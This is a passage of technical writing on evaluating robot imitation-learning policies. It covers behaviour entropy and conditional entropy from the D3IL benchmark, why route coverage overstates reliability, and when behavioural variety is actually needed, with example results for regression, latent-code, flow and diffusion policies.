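These calculations assume that the rollouts are independent. In a simulator without randomness, a regression policy repeats the same rollout from a given starting point, so running it 29 times reveals no more than running it once. Testing such a policy requires 29 different starting points.

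### Measuring variety

*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3IL, a set of simulated robot tasks with several valid solutions each. D3IL lists the valid behaviours for every task and includes about the same number of human demonstrations of each. In the Pushing task, for example, the robot pushes two blocks into two target zones. It can push either block first, and into either zone, which gives four behaviours with 500 demonstrations each.

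Their measure, *behaviour entropy*, applies the formula for the entropy of modes in a dataset to the share of rollouts in which the policy uses each behaviour. They take the logarithm to base B, the number of valid behaviours, so the result runs from 0, if the policy always uses the same behaviour, to 1, if it uses every behaviour equally often.

Pooling rollouts from different starting points can make a policy look more varied than it is. Suppose a policy always passes the obstacle on the left when it starts left of centre and on the right when it starts right of centre. Its pooled entropy is 1 if half the rollouts start on each side, even though it never varies from any one starting point. Jia and colleagues therefore also define a *conditional* behaviour entropy. They calculate it for each starting point and then average the results, which gives 0 for this policy.

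On the Pushing task, the latent-code policy ACT succeeded in 95.1% of attempts with an entropy of 0.07, while a diffusion policy succeeded in 92.0% with an entropy of 0.86. These appear to be conditional entropies, since every regression policy in the comparison scored exactly 0. An entropy of 0.07 corresponds to using one behaviour 98% of the time and another 2%. An entropy of 0.86 could mean using one behaviour 54% of the time and each of the other three about 15%. The difference in success is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the two policies were about equally reliable, even though the diffusion policy varied its behaviour much more.

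Jia and colleagues selected the networks for this test by their error on held-out demonstrations, because testing every candidate in simulation would have taken too much computation. Other versions of the same policies might therefore have done better.

Estimating conditional entropy requires several rollouts from each starting point. If a policy splits evenly between two behaviours, two rollouts will show the same behaviour half the time, so the estimate averages 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. With ten rollouts, it averages 0.92.

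Variety can also disappear during training. After 200 passes through the data, Datres and colleagues' flow policy for block pushing achieved 1.61 of two goals, and the order in which it pushed the blocks had an entropy of 0.99 bits. After 1,000 passes, these had fallen to 0.47 goals and 0 bits. Testing the policy at several stages of training catches this, but the final success rate should be measured on new rollouts.

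### Covering every route and still failing

A policy can use every valid behaviour and still be unreliable. Datres and colleagues' four synthetic navigation tasks show this clearly because the valid routes are known. The policy predicts a complete path of 60 points from one picture of the layout and cannot correct it later. A path succeeds if it avoids the obstacles, ends close to a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration. The length requirement rules out shortcuts that follow none of the demonstrated routes.

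Regression never succeeded on any of the four tasks, because its paths ran between the valid routes. The table shows results for the two hardest tasks, which have 16 routes each. *Coverage* is the share of routes that the policy completed at least once.

| Policy | Corridors, success | Corridors, coverage | Goals in a circle, success | Goals in a circle, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
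| Latent code | 47% | 94% | 48% | 100% |
| Discrete codes | 52% | 94% | 52% | 99% |
| Flow | 44% | 98% | 49% | 99% |
| Diffusion | 41% | 95% | 44% | 97% |

Across these two tasks, the seven generative policies tested had average success rates of 37% to 52%, even though they covered nearly all the routes.

High coverage is easy to reach with many rollouts, because one success is enough to cover a route. Each test used 200 rollouts. A policy that succeeds in 45% of them, with its successes spread evenly over 16 routes, completes each route between five and six times on average and has only a 0.3% chance of missing any given route. Even a policy that fails nine times out of ten would cover about 71% of the routes. Coverage therefore shows whether a policy has lost a mode, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

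Averaging results over training runs can also hide a failed run. On the task with four routes, the policy with discrete codes averaged 67% for both success and coverage over three runs. This suggests two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure, rather than three mediocre policies. An engineer who sees the results of each run can discard the failed one.

### When variety is required

One reliable behaviour is enough for many robots, as it was for tissue grasping, and it makes them predictable to people working nearby.

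Variety is useful in competitive games, where an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. It is also necessary when a policy stands in for people, for example as simulated traffic for testing a self-driving car. Such a policy should also use each behaviour about as often as people do, which matters much less in most other applications.

A robot whose usual route can be blocked also needs to be able to switch to another, and choosing at random doesn't give it that ability. A policy that passes on each side half of the time, regardless of obstacles, hits a van parked on the left in half of its attempts. Running the policy with the left side blocked, then with the right side blocked, tests whether it takes the open side and succeeds each time. A policy that always goes left on an open road may pass both tests, so an entropy of 0 there doesn't prove that it can't switch.

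The test scenes should also include hazards the policy cannot observe, such as the hidden cyclist, because a policy that picks a side at random can succeed every time on an empty road.
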